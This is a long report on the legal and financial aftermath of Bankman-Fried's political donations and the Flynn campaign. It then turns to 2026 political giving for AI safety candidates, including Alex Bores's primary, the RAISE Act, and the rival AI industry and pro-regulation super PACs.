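Singh pleaded guilty in February 2023. He told the court that he had made donations in his own name with money that came partly from Alameda, and that he shared the recipients' politics but had not chosen them, according to Al Jazeera's *Bankman Frieds Close Associate Pleads Guilty To Criminal Charges*. VTDigger (2023) reported that he had also paid for $1 million of advertising for Becca Balint in the primary for Vermont's House seat. His $1 million gift to Protect Our Future fits the same pattern. If that money was Bankman-Fried's, he supplied about 86% of what the PAC raised by the end of June 2022, not 82%.

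The $23 million that Bankman-Fried gave Protect Our Future in his own name does not match either of the prosecutors' descriptions of an illegal contribution, because he used no straw donor and corporations may legally give to super PACs. The objection to it is that some or all of the money belonged to FTX's customers.

Salame pleaded guilty in September 2023 to conspiring to make unlawful contributions and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Prosecutors accepted that he had not known at the time that Bankman-Fried was stealing from customers. They asked for five to seven years in prison, but Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to seven and a half, as their office announced in *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*.

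### The charge that no jury heard

The last of the eight counts in Bankman-Fried's first indictment, in December 2022, accused him of conspiring to break campaign finance law. He was then in the Bahamas and agreed to extradition, but the warrant of surrender that the Bahamian foreign minister signed listed every count except the one on campaign finance.

Under the rule of specialty in international law, a country that obtains a defendant by extradition may try them only on the charges covered by the extradition. Bankman-Fried asked the court to dismiss the campaign finance count under this rule. Kaplan (2023) refused in *Memorandum Opinion* because only the Bahamas could invoke the rule. He also declined to order a separate trial, since the evidence on donations would overlap with the evidence of fraud. Prosecutors believed the count had been left out of the extradition by mistake, but promised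 to drop it if the Bahamas objected. The Bahamian government then told them that it had not extradited Bankman-Fried on that count, so they could not take it to trial.

Prosecutors instead made the donations part of the fraud case. In August 2023 they filed a new indictment alleging that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to help fund more than $100 million of contributions, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Sam Bankman-Fried Charged with Using $100 Million in Stolen Funds*. Kaplan allowed the jury to hear about the contributions as evidence of motive and of how the conspirators worked together. On 2 November 2023 the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Kaplan sentenced him the following March to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion, as prosecutors announced in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years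 In Prison*.

No court has therefore convicted Bankman-Fried of a campaign finance crime, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors had not proved the donation scheme at trial. But the evidence for it is strong. Two of his colleagues pleaded guilty to it, and Singh described it under oath, though he was testifying after a guilty plea and had a reason to help the prosecution. Prosecutors also had bank records, a group chat called "Donation Processing", and a spreadsheet tracking which gifts went out under whose name.

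### Who gave the money back

Many politicians responded to the collapse by giving their FTX money to charity, Fortune (2023) reported. In February 2023 FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects money for the company's creditors, told recipients that they still owed the money even if they had given it to charity. It gave them until the end of the month to repay and threatened to sue for the money with interest, according to The Wealth Advisor. In March federal prosecutors also began sending letters.

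Jason, an EA Forum member with legal expertise, explained in a discussion of another of the estate's lawsuits that an estate can recover a payment without showing that the recipient did anything wrong, and can even pursue people who received the money second-hand. A business can defend itself by showing that it gave something of roughly equal value in return, but a political committee would find this hard to argue about a donation.

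Repayment was slow at first. By mid-March 2024, 251 candidates and committees had returned $3,348,957 to the government, an average of about $13,300 each, and eight had returned $281,356 to the estate. These repayments totaled less than 4% of the $100 million.

The big party groups returned larger sums. By December 2024 the estate had recovered $14.5 million, including $3 million from Senate Majority PAC and $6 million from House Majority PAC, according to The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations*. House Majority PAC repaid the same amount Bankman-Fried had given it in April 2022, a week before its ads for Flynn became public. Two more super PACs, Future Forward and Women Vote, refunded over $4.4 million in February 2025. *Dem Super PACs Refund FTX Money Under DOJ Pressure* (Shaw, 2025) notes that they did so more than two years after the fraud came to light and only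 once prosecutors pressed them.

These sums and what the government had collected by March 2024 add up to about $22 million, roughly a fifth of the total. The true figure is higher because the Michigan Democratic Party also repaid everything it had received, and Senate Majority PAC made further payments in December 2024 and December 2025, which left it owing $1 million, according to NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins' Tainted Contributions*.

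The estate also filed 23 lawsuits on one day in November 2024, some of them against political groups such as FWD.US, which Mark Zuckerberg had founded (Fortune, 2024). In July 2025 it agreed to drop six suits against political organisations over about $28.75 million (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*). Suits like these often end in settlements, so the six groups did not necessarily keep the money.

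Most of the recipients had spent the donations long before anyone asked for them back. In effect, their later donors covered the bill.

### The $500,000 gift to Oregon's Democrats

FTX money reached Oregon a second time in 2022. On 4 October the Democratic Party of Oregon received $500,000, the largest contribution in its history, according to Jaquiss's *Democratic Party of Oregon Finally Repays Mysterious FTX-Related Contribution* (2023). The party first reported the donor as Prime Trust, a Nevada financial company that had only passed the money on. After repeated questions from The Oregonian, the party changed the donor's name to Nishad Singh (The Corvallis Advocate's *Oregon Democratic Party Fined by Election Officials, Donor Faces Further Investigation*).

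Protect Our Future had made the same mistake six months earlier. Its first donor report listed $14 million from Prime Trust. After Politico wrote about this, Prime Trust replied that the money was not its own, as Election Law Blog noted at the time. The PAC amended its report within days. A party official who searched for Prime Trust in October could have found the story.

State officials concluded that the party had not investigated very thoroughly. A lawyer for the state wrote that no reasonable person would have been satisfied with what the party heard about Singh, that he "prefers Prime Trust (though not strongly)". The remark appears in a local news digest with the same title as Jaquiss's article, *Democratic Party of Oregon Finally Repays Mysterious FTX-Related Contribution*.

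The state proposed a $35,000 fine but settled for a $15,000 late filing fee, or 3% of the gift. The party also agreed to spot checks of its finances, with a penalty of up to $50,000 if it broke the agreement (Dake, 2023, *State election officials fine Democratic Party of Oregon for cryptocurrency donation flap*). The party blamed Singh, saying the case "boiled down to an individual lying about a donation".

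Giving under a false name is a felony in Oregon, but the state's justice department decided in July 2024 not to charge anyone. OPB (2024) reported that the department would have had to prove that Singh knowingly used another name, and that miscommunication or carelessness would not have been enough. The department also found no evidence that the party had knowingly accepted money under a false name. Singh had no obvious reason to hide, since Oregon had no contribution limits and he could legally have given the whole sum under his own name.

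The corrected report may still have named the wrong donor, because the gift came during months when, by Singh's own account, he was giving away money that was partly Alameda's. The party's lawyer argued in February 2023 that the federal investigations could undermine the state's case for a penalty (Willamette Week, 2023).

The party had passed most of its money on to candidates and could not afford to repay the gift alone. Senator Jeff Merkley, who had condemned House Majority PAC for backing Flynn, contributed $100,000 from his own committee, and Governor Tina Kotek and Senator Ron Wyden did the same. Three members of the US House gave a combined $90,000, and the party took $122,000 from its federal account. It repaid the $500,000 in July 2023.

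### What became of the two organisations

Protect Our Future had almost finished its work before FTX failed. It reported its last independent expenditure on 19 August 2022 and raised only about $332,000 after the end of August. By the end of the year it had spent $28.2 million of the $28.5 million it had raised, leaving $334,468, according to *Protect Our Future PAC*. That source also links to pages for the 2024 and 2026 elections, so the committee may have stayed registered, but it does not seem to have returned to campaigning.

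If the government or the FTX estate had demanded Bankman-Fried's $23 million back, the PAC could have returned about 1.5% of it. The rest had gone to television stations, printers and consultants, who had provided goods or services in return and so had a good defence against a claim. No repayment by the PAC seems to have become public. Flynn's campaign never held any of the money.

Guarding Against Pandemics is harder to trace. To rebut Bankman-Fried's claim to credit for charitable giving, prosecutors wrote that customers' money had also funded the group through Alameda. FTX's collapse cut off the group's best-known funder, but neither it nor Protect Our Future seems to have announced that it was closing.

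### What this adds to the argument over Flynn

The fraud cannot explain why Flynn lost. Alameda's lenders began calling in their loans the month of the primary, but voters could not have known that Alameda would repay the lenders with customers' deposits. Any Oregon voters who rejected Flynn because of Bankman-Fried's backing were objecting to a rich outsider in the cryptocurrency business.

Critics who suspected that Bankman-Fried was buying influence for his industry were partly right about his political giving as a whole. Salame wrote privately that the aim was to replace opponents of cryptocurrency in both parties with supporters. But prosecutors also listed legislation on Bankman-Fried's "other causes" among the aims of the donations, and those causes may have included pandemics. The estate's lawsuit against his charitable foundation quotes him on the need to do some biosecurity work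 for public relations and political reasons. Jason thought this a weak point in the complaint, because companies often give to charity for such reasons, but it does suggest that Bankman-Fried expected the pandemic cause to help his reputation as well as the world. Nothing that emerged shows that he chose Flynn for his views on cryptocurrency.

The collapse does more damage to the view that the campaign was a reasonable bet. Bankman-Fried took long odds for a large gain, which may be reasonable with one's own fortune, but some of FTX's customers had their life savings on the exchange and had not agreed to risk them on an Oregon primary. Prosecutors told Kaplan that Bankman-Fried still thought it rational to impose great risks on others for a goal he considered worthy, and gave this as a reason for a long sentence. The people who gave Flynn up to $5,800 of their own money can still defend their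 decision with the reasons they gave at the time.

The PAC's dependence on one person also looks worse in hindsight. In May 2022, the argument for having a dozen donors was about how the money looked to voters. FTX's collapse that November added the risk of losing the main donor. Protect Our Future and Guarding Against Pandemics lost their backer at the same moment, as did any plan to spend $1 billion on later elections.

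Better checks on the money would probably not have exposed the fraud. Alameda sent its lenders false balance sheets, and they had far more at stake than a PAC's treasurer. Even Salame, who had overseen the accounts that received customers' deposits, did not know that Bankman-Fried was stealing them. A treasurer who received Singh's $1 million would have seen only a transfer from a wealthy executive. But the treasurer could have asked donors to state in writing that the money was theirs and not a loan or payment from a company. Singh would then have had to lie, admit the truth or withdraw the gift. A PAC could also keep a reserve for repayments, as some politicians did once they realised that the estate might sue.

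### The debate among effective altruists

After the collapse, some members of the movement studied the court documents closely, and Jason summarised several for the EA Forum. He was surprised by how much prosecutors emphasised Bankman-Fried's beliefs about altruism and expected value, and by their argument that these beliefs made him dangerous. Jason still thought that Bankman-Fried's theft from ordinary people who had trusted him justified a sentence at the top of the 40-to-50-year range that prosecutors wanted.

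Forum members also asked who else had known about the misuse of deposits. One asked whether it mattered that the estate's lawsuit against the foundation did not accuse the foundation's staff of knowing. Jason advised against reading much into this, since the estate could easily add the allegation later, but thought it very unlikely that the staff had known. Someone running a fraud tells as few people as possible, and the staff had no need to know. What prosecutors said about Salame supports this, and the same reasoning probably applies even more to people at the PAC, who worked further from the company.

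In a lawsuit, the estate accused the foundation of careless spending, alleging that staff had agreed to a $3.25 million gift without knowing whether the recipient was a nonprofit. The allegations were not about election spending, but they raised the same concern as the millions spent late in the Oregon race, that the people spending Bankman-Fried's money were under little pressure to check what they were buying.

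By 2025 Forum members were again asking one another to donate to candidates. In 2022, an opponent could say that a candidate's money came from a cryptocurrency billionaire with strange ideas, and Yglesias could reply that the billionaire had lived by his ideals since he was a student. After Bankman-Fried's trial that defence no longer worked, and opponents could bring up his name against donors from the movement who had never met him. Donors could answer by showing that the money was their own, which is easiest with gifts that are small, legally capped and public.

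## Later gifts from individual donors to candidates

Jeff Kaufman and his wife, Julia, gave money to Flynn in 2022. Four years later Kaufman decided that political donations should be his main form of giving, and he explained why on the EA Forum in *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026).

Kaufman works at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to spot engineered pathogens early. He and Julia had not given to a political campaign since college. They preferred charitable funds, whose staff have more time to compare options, but such funds cannot give to candidates. Snyder-Beattie's endorsement of Flynn did not convince Kaufman at first. Flynn's work on pandemics impressed Julia, and Kaufman agreed to donate after talking to her and others for several days.

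Flynn lost, Kaufman wrote, "and not for lack of funding". Kaufman's main lesson was that donors should find out early whether a candidate appeals to voters, and that having already won local office in the area is a very good sign. Eth gave candidates similar advice. Kaufman still believed that individuals could do a lot of good by giving to the right candidate, but for more than three years he did not find one, though he did not look hard.

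In autumn 2025 Kaufman met Eric Neyman, who was forming a group to find and rank political donations by how much they would help the long-term future. Neyman's first choice was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Kaufman read Neyman's estimate, talked to friends and spoke briefly with Bores. He was glad that voters had already elected Bores once, and donated to him. He later gave to several other candidates, mostly Democrats, on the advice of Neyman's group and others.

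### Why Kaufman made politics his main cause

Kaufman argued that his own few thousand dollars could fill a gap that far larger sums could not, because most money set aside for charity cannot legally go to candidates. That includes money in donor-advised funds, accounts that let people take a tax deduction now and choose the charities later. Kaufman expected these accounts to hold much of the money that Anthropic's employees were likely to donate. Rich people with money elsewhere face the same contribution limits as he does. In *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think*, lincolnq (2025) had advised people who might give to politics not to put too much into donor-advised funds.

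Snyder-Beattie had made the same point about Flynn's campaign, and Kaufman extended it into a plan for giving. The argument is a good one about a campaign's own funds, but it applies less to the race as a whole, because rich people can still give unlimited amounts to super PACs, as they did for Bores.

The commenter Ian Turner thought Kaufman underrated how hard it is to choose an adviser. Turner trusted GiveWell because he had checked parts of its published reasoning himself. An adviser on elections has opponents, so it has to keep its most important information private, and if it gains many followers, political operatives will try to influence it. Kaufman answered that difficulty is normal, since he could not easily say how much good his own job did either. He thought the remedy was for people to work on the question full time. That addresses whether anyone can evaluate candidates, but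 Turner was asking how an outsider could tell who does it well.

Kaufman first came across the idea in a 2021 post by Rachel Shu, which recommended that small donors contribute to election campaigns. In a June 2026 comment, Shu wrote that she had published the post as part of a coordinated political strategy, in which she had a minor role, to prepare readers for a post like Snyder-Beattie's. Kaufman's account does not suggest that he knew this when he gave. Some donors who thought they had come to the idea on their own had therefore read material that supporters had prepared.

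### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores had represented the Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly since January 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and had worked for the data company Palantir, which he says he left over its work on immigration enforcement. On 20 October 2025 he announced that he would run for Congress in the 12th district, in the middle of Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring after 34 years in Congress. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides the election.

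Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI systems. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY*, the law requires the largest developers to publish a plan each year for assessing and reducing risks, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue companies that fail to report or that lie. Bores and his co-sponsor originally wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, but lowered them to $1 million and $3 million to match a similar law in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

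### What a gift to Bores was worth

Neyman published his case on the day Bores entered the race. Snyder-Beattie had argued that money would free up Flynn's time and so raise his chances. Neyman instead estimated how many votes a donation would add and how likely those votes were to decide the race.

- He assumed that the gap between first and second place could be anything from 0 to 30 points, that Bores had a 2 in 3 chance of finishing in the top two, and that he was then equally likely to come first or second. This gives a chance of 1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 90, that Bores would lose by less than a point. A more detailed model raised it a little, and Neyman settled on 1.6% for a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes.
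- He took $100 as the cost of winning one more vote in an ordinary primary, and tripled it for New York.
- A thousand votes would then cost $300,000 and raise Bores's chance by 1.6 points, or about $190,000 per point.
- Money on the first day would be 2.5 times as valuable, because strong early fundraising attracts endorsements. That brought the cost down to $75,000.
- Finally, he added about 10% because a well-funded Bores might provoke more spending by his opponents, which made it about $85,000.

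Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the calculation the following month, using ranges for most of the inputs. He found the structure very reasonable. But Neyman's $100 per vote came mainly from figures that experts used in conversation, and a 15-minute search found only loosely relevant studies. For gifts made after the first day, Dickens thought there was an even chance that a point cost between $36,000 and $380,000. He inferred that Neyman's range was about $49,000 to $210,000. He also suspected that the allowance for provoking opponents was too small.

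In April 2026 Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) cut the estimate to about a quarter. Early money no longer had its extra value, and both sides had spent so much that another dollar bought fewer votes. A $3,500 gift would win about five votes, or $700 each, where he had earlier expected about 12. The race had also stayed close, which pushed the value of a vote back up. His changes multiply out to

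0.041% ÷ 2.5 ÷ 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 0.01%

as the chance that one such gift would change the winner. The table sets this beside the estimates for Flynn. The maximum gift for a primary was $2,900 in 2022 and $3,500 in 2026.

| Estimate | Cost of one more point of winning chance | Chance that one maximum gift changes the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie on Flynn, February 2022 | $500,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
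| Stein-Perlman on Flynn, May 2022 | $5 million | 1 in 170,000 |
| Neyman on Bores, first day | $85,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Neyman on Bores, April 2026 | $350,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

By April the two optimistic estimates were close, although they were reached in different ways. Neyman's is easier to check, because a reader can dispute the price of a vote without rejecting the rest. It also avoids the mistake some of Flynn's supporters made of treating even odds as a sign of a close vote. A commenter on Kaufman's post later repeated the mistake by advising donors to give to candidates whose odds were nearest 50%.

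What a victory would be worth remained as uncertain as it was in 2022. Neyman guessed that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would change the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for a tenth of those decisions, that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and that he would do as much good again in other ways, such as a later cabinet post:

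5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

Nobody has measured how much one member improves Congress on any subject, and if the 2% were 0.2%, the gift would be worth a tenth as much. Dickens pointed out that his check covered only the cost of winning the seat, while donors want to know what the seat would achieve.

Neyman also advised caution, which Flynn's early backers mostly had not done. He called Bores an underdog with a 20% chance, asked for arguments against giving, and told readers who felt rushed to wait, even though he thought waiting would make their gift less effective. He warned that donations are public and that the Trump administration might hold gifts to Democrats against people who wanted federal jobs. He thought a junior policy researcher in Washington who had never made such a gift would probably do better not to give.

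### The money on each side

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC, announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat Bores. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). The group says that it supports AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead.

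Neyman thought the group opposing Bores cared more about making an example of him than about changing the result. He reasoned that Bores was likely to lose anyway, and that the group could then take the credit and frighten other legislators away from AI safety. Neyman's contacts in Washington told him the tactic was working. The group's model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had spent against Katie Porter in her failed 2024 Senate run.

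Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million attacking Bores by April and $7.6 million by the last weeks of the race. Fortune (2026) reported a final total of $8 million. A supporter of Bores complained on the EA Forum that the ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir and did not mention AI safety, where the group's position was unpopular. Protect Our Future had also mostly left its cause out of its ads, though it was promoting a candidate.

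Super PACs that favour AI regulation responded by spending $19 million in support of Bores, much of it from a group that Anthropic helped to fund. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged $3.5 million. On 4 June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million spent in support of Bores and $4.2 million against him. The tracker lagged somewhat behind the groups' own accounts, but Bores's allies still seem to have spent well over half of their money in the last three weeks of the campaign.

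Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, spent another $10 million to help Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member and the favourite. Outside spending probably totalled about $37 million. Our Town Downtown, a local newspaper, gave $27 million as the total for all super PACs, but that equals the AI money alone.

### Dream NYC

One of the smaller groups behind Bores, Dream NYC, got nearly all its money from a few employees of AI companies and a trading firm. Dream NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers April to 3 June, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the main donors before then. Together they account for all of the $1,204,010 that the group had raised:

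| Donors | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic | $790,000 | 66% |
| An employee of OpenAI | $200,000 | 17% |
| Two employees of Jane Street, the trading firm | $150,000 | 12% |
| Everyone else | $64,010 | 5% |

Flynn's critics had suggested that a dozen donors would look better than one, but Dream NYC still got about two-thirds of its money from one person. However, the group accounted for a small part of the spending for Bores, and Ziegler gave under his own name.

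Dream NYC (2026) reported that it had spent $1,665,772 supporting Bores by 11 June. It had $103,921 on 3 June and spent about $747,000 on him after that, so it must have raised at least $640,000 more or owed that much in unpaid bills. Its next regular report was not due until July, so, as in Oregon, people voting in June could see the spending but not who had paid for the last part of it.

People who worked for AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. By early June, Transformer had counted 56 contributions from Anthropic's staff, worth $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI's, worth $57,500, although OpenAI's president was funding the attacks on Bores. Including staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta, the total was 122 contributions worth $356,550.

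### The result

Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% to Bores's 35%, with most votes counted, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, had 10%. Roughly 100,000 people voted, so Bores lost by about 4,000 votes.

A few more donors could not have closed the gap. At Neyman's April rate of five votes per $3,500, Bores would have needed about 800 more maximum gifts, or $2.8 million. Super PACs spent $19 million for him, but Cox's figures suggest why that much larger sum might not have been enough. Even at the top of Cox's range for Democratic primaries, $19 million of super PAC money has only as much effect as about $2.3 million in a campaign's own account. This supports Kaufman's view that direct contributions are unusually valuable, but the estimates come from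 races before 2019, and Leading the Future's attacks probably cancelled some of the super PACs' support.

Neyman believed that the attacks had helped Bores. They brought him national coverage about billionaires trying to stop him, which a first-time candidate for Congress rarely gets, and by April Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20% to 30%. Bores won 35% of the vote, well above the 25% Neyman had guessed in October. Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quoted a critic who took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the loss. Neither point proves that the attacks helped, since Bores might have gained support anyway as voters got to know him.

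Bores's rivals also attacked him over the money spent to support him. At a debate in early June, which Fortune (2026) covered, Lasher said Bores was telling "half the story" and named Anthropic and "a crypto billionaire" as Bores's backers. Schlossberg argued that tech companies would love the regulation Bores proposed. Leading the Future called Bores the only candidate in the race who was bought and paid for. On election night, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". Flynn's opponents had made similar criticisms about Bankman-Fried.

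### How Bores and Flynn compare

| | Flynn, 2022 | Bores, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office held | None | State Assembly since 2023 |
| Record on his main issue | Policy research and a pandemic plan that Congress barely funded | Sponsor of an AI safety law |
| Local base | Moved back to Oregon in 2020; ten named donors in the state by the end of March | Born in New York City; represented the eastern side of the district |
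| Donors | About 450 from outside Oregon | At least 122 contributions from staff of five AI companies |
| Outside money in support | $13.2 million | $19 million |
| Attack ads by outside groups | His main backer attacked Salinas in the last week | Leading the Future attacked him for seven months |
| Result | 18.4%, 18 points behind | 35%, 4 points behind |

The first three rows are what Eth and Kaufman would have wanted. Bores had won elections in the area, and voters could judge what he would do about AI from a law he had passed. Voters in Oregon had complained that they could not tell what Flynn had done. A local record is therefore a plausible reason Bores came so much closer, although he also had more outside money, fewer serious rivals and months of national publicity.

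Bores's record was not enough for him to win, because Lasher had one too. Lasher held the same office as Bores, had worked for Nadler and Hochul, and was endorsed by both. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* describes the race as a contest between the assembly members for the West Side and the East Side. In both this primary and Flynn's, the winner was a state legislator endorsed by the governor. Stein-Perlman had said in February 2022 that such endorsements mattered more than the things Flynn's supporters were excited about, and Neyman expected them to make Lasher the favourite.

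Protect Our Future attacked Flynn's opponent Salinas, but as of 4 June Transformer's tracker listed no AI super PAC spending against any of Bores's opponents. Bores conceded graciously and stopped someone in the crowd who began to boo Lasher.

Lasher won with $10 million in support from Bloomberg, which makes it harder to say that voters simply punish candidates for a billionaire's backing. But New Yorkers had known Bloomberg for decades, and Lasher had many other supporters. The comparison fits the idea that rich outsiders hurt a candidate more than rich locals do, but the two races differ in too many other ways to test it.

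### Scott Wiener

Neyman's second choice was Scott Wiener, who ran for the House in California's 11th district, in San Francisco. Like Bores, Wiener had a record on AI. As a state senator, he wrote SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that the governor vetoed, and the weaker transparency law that California adopted the following year. Neyman ranked him slightly below Bores, mainly because he was more confident that Bores would keep putting AI safety first.

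He recommended giving Wiener $7,000, twice what he was by then suggesting for Bores. In New York, the second $3,500 could pay only for a general election that the Democrat was certain to win. California's top-two primary can send two Democrats to the general election, so the second gift can matter there.

Wiener won, but he had represented San Francisco in various offices for about 15 years and might well have won without these donors, so it is hard to tell from his victory what their money did. His victory does show that a candidate with a record of writing AI safety laws can be elected to Congress. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and criticising the industry's super PACs, as Axios reported.

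### Lessons and resemblances

Only some of the differences between 2022 and 2026 reflect lessons from Flynn's campaign. Kaufman says outright that he wanted a candidate whom voters had already chosen because he did not want to repeat his earlier mistake. He is one donor, but he describes his own reasons and had little to gain by inventing them.

The evidence on Neyman is less direct. He published his estimate and asked for counterarguments, as Stein-Perlman and Habryka had asked donors to do in 2022, and he thanked Stein-Perlman for comments on the post. But he had been writing about political donations for several years and may have done this anyway. He said he chose Bores because of the RAISE Act, Bores's grasp of the technical details and his honesty. Bores's time in the legislature mattered to Neyman mostly because of what Bores had done there.

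Other resemblances to the critics' advice probably have different causes. Flynn hardly mentioned AI, while Bores made it one of his main subjects, though this was not planned. In October Neyman expected Bores to say little about AI because few voters were thinking about it, but Leading the Future's decision to attack him changed that. Donors could also back a legislator with an AI safety law because states were passing such laws by 2025. In 2022 there were hardly any such legislators to support.

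Donors could test Kaufman's lesson by taking all the candidates Neyman's group recommended and comparing those who had held office with those who had not. Neyman argued for Bores publicly, but he considered most other opportunities too sensitive to describe and sent detailed recommendations only to people who filled in a form. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the group's choices did overall, which is the problem Turner had raised.

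## Super PACs for AI regulation in the 2026 elections

Most of the outside money behind Alex Bores came from Public First, a network of groups that campaigns for stricter rules on AI developers. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started it in late 2025. Carson said in the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* that supporters of regulation had to respond because Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, was trying to repeat the cryptocurrency industry's success in the 2024 elections.

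Two more super PACs joined them in 2026, Guardrails Alliance in June and Tomorrow Together in September. Both mainly attacked candidates who were backed by AI industry money or, in their view, sided with the industry.

By 6 November, the groups that favour regulation had spent $44.4 million on independent expenditures and the industry side had spent $27.9 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide that uses data from Transformer's tracker. Protect Our Future spent $24.2 million in 2022.

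### Who paid

Public First's money goes first to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit funds three super PACs, which must name theirs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. The third, also called Public First, had bought no advertising of its own by 2 December and had passed most of its money to the other two.

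The nonprofit's best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". None of the $40 million should therefore have paid for ads supporting Bores, but it may still have helped by letting the nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

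Those other donors gave a lot. Public First Action announced in June that it had raised about $80 million, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. Some of the rest went into elections. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the Public First super PAC:

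$15.4 million + $7.9 million + $1 million = $24.3 million.

If Anthropic's restriction held, all $24.3 million came from donors the public cannot identify. This sum is about as much as Protect Our Future spent in all of 2022.

The super PACs also received money directly from donors whose names they had to disclose. The Public First super PAC had raised $4.91 million by the end of September, according to Transformer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and four other Anthropic employees gave a total of $2.15 million. Michael Cohen, who researches AI policy at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000.

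This donor base was closer than Protect Our Future's to the dozen varied donors that a reader of Yglesias's article had suggested. But nearly two-thirds of the Public First super PAC's money came from people at one company, so an opponent could still trace it to one set of business interests.

Voters in 2026 could learn less about who was paying than Oregonians could in 2022, when the local press quickly named Bankman-Fried. Jobs and Democracy got 74% of its money from Public First Action, and nobody outside that organisation can tell whether most of it came from one rich person or from hundreds of people.

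Guardrails Alliance was more open about its funding. Gage lists its funders as employees of AI companies and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Brookings describes it as the work of rank-and-file staff at the leading AI companies who have been collecting small donations. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Gage puts the two groups in the same camp and describes that camp's backers as tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic Party donors. Both groups are super PACs, so they have to report their donors.

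### Whom they supported and attacked

As of 1 December, Transformer's tracker showed that Jobs and Democracy had made $18.49 million in independent expenditures, $15.03 million (81%) of it on Bores. Protect Our Future spent a smaller share, 47%, on the Oregon race in 2022.

| Group | Race or races | Spending per race ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, 2022 | Flynn's primary | 11.4 |
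| Protect Our Future, 2022 | Its 17 other candidates | 0.76 on average |
| Jobs and Democracy | Bores's primary | 15.0 |
| Jobs and Democracy | Its five other races | 0.69 on average |
| Defending Our Values | Celeste Maloy's primary in Utah | at least 0.95 |
| Tomorrow Together | Two Senate races | 1.25 on average |
| Tomorrow Together | Four House races | 1.0 on average |
| Guardrails Alliance | Its first three House races | 0.4 on average |

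Much like Protect Our Future, Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm of Public First, spent modest amounts on several races and an enormous amount on one. Yglesias had advised spreading money over more races, and Carson said in July that he expected to be active in 50 to 60 by the end of the midterms, but by December Jobs and Democracy had reported spending in only six. Leading the Future was spending heavily against Bores, whereas no outside group had attacked Flynn when Protect Our Future bought most of its ads.

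Public First also did better at following Eth's main lesson, which was to choose people with a political record. Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a sitting congresswoman from North Carolina, and $599,445 opposing the Republican Gabe Evans in Colorado. Evans's opponent, Manny Rutinel, had promoted AI regulation in the state legislature and made it central to his campaign. In Nebraska the network supported Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican whom Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* calls an outspoken advocate of AI safety.

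Its reasons for supporting Maloy, a congresswoman seeking a redrawn Utah seat, were less obvious. The group told the Los Angeles Times that she had worked on AI regulation and shown leadership among Republicans. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, agreed with her about the data center that worried local voters. He suspected that the group really backed her because of Stewart, who had held her seat in Congress before her. Flynn's supporters had learned that a personal connection is a poor reason for a donor to trust a candidate, but Maloy's connection to Stewart does not show that her AI work was a pretext.

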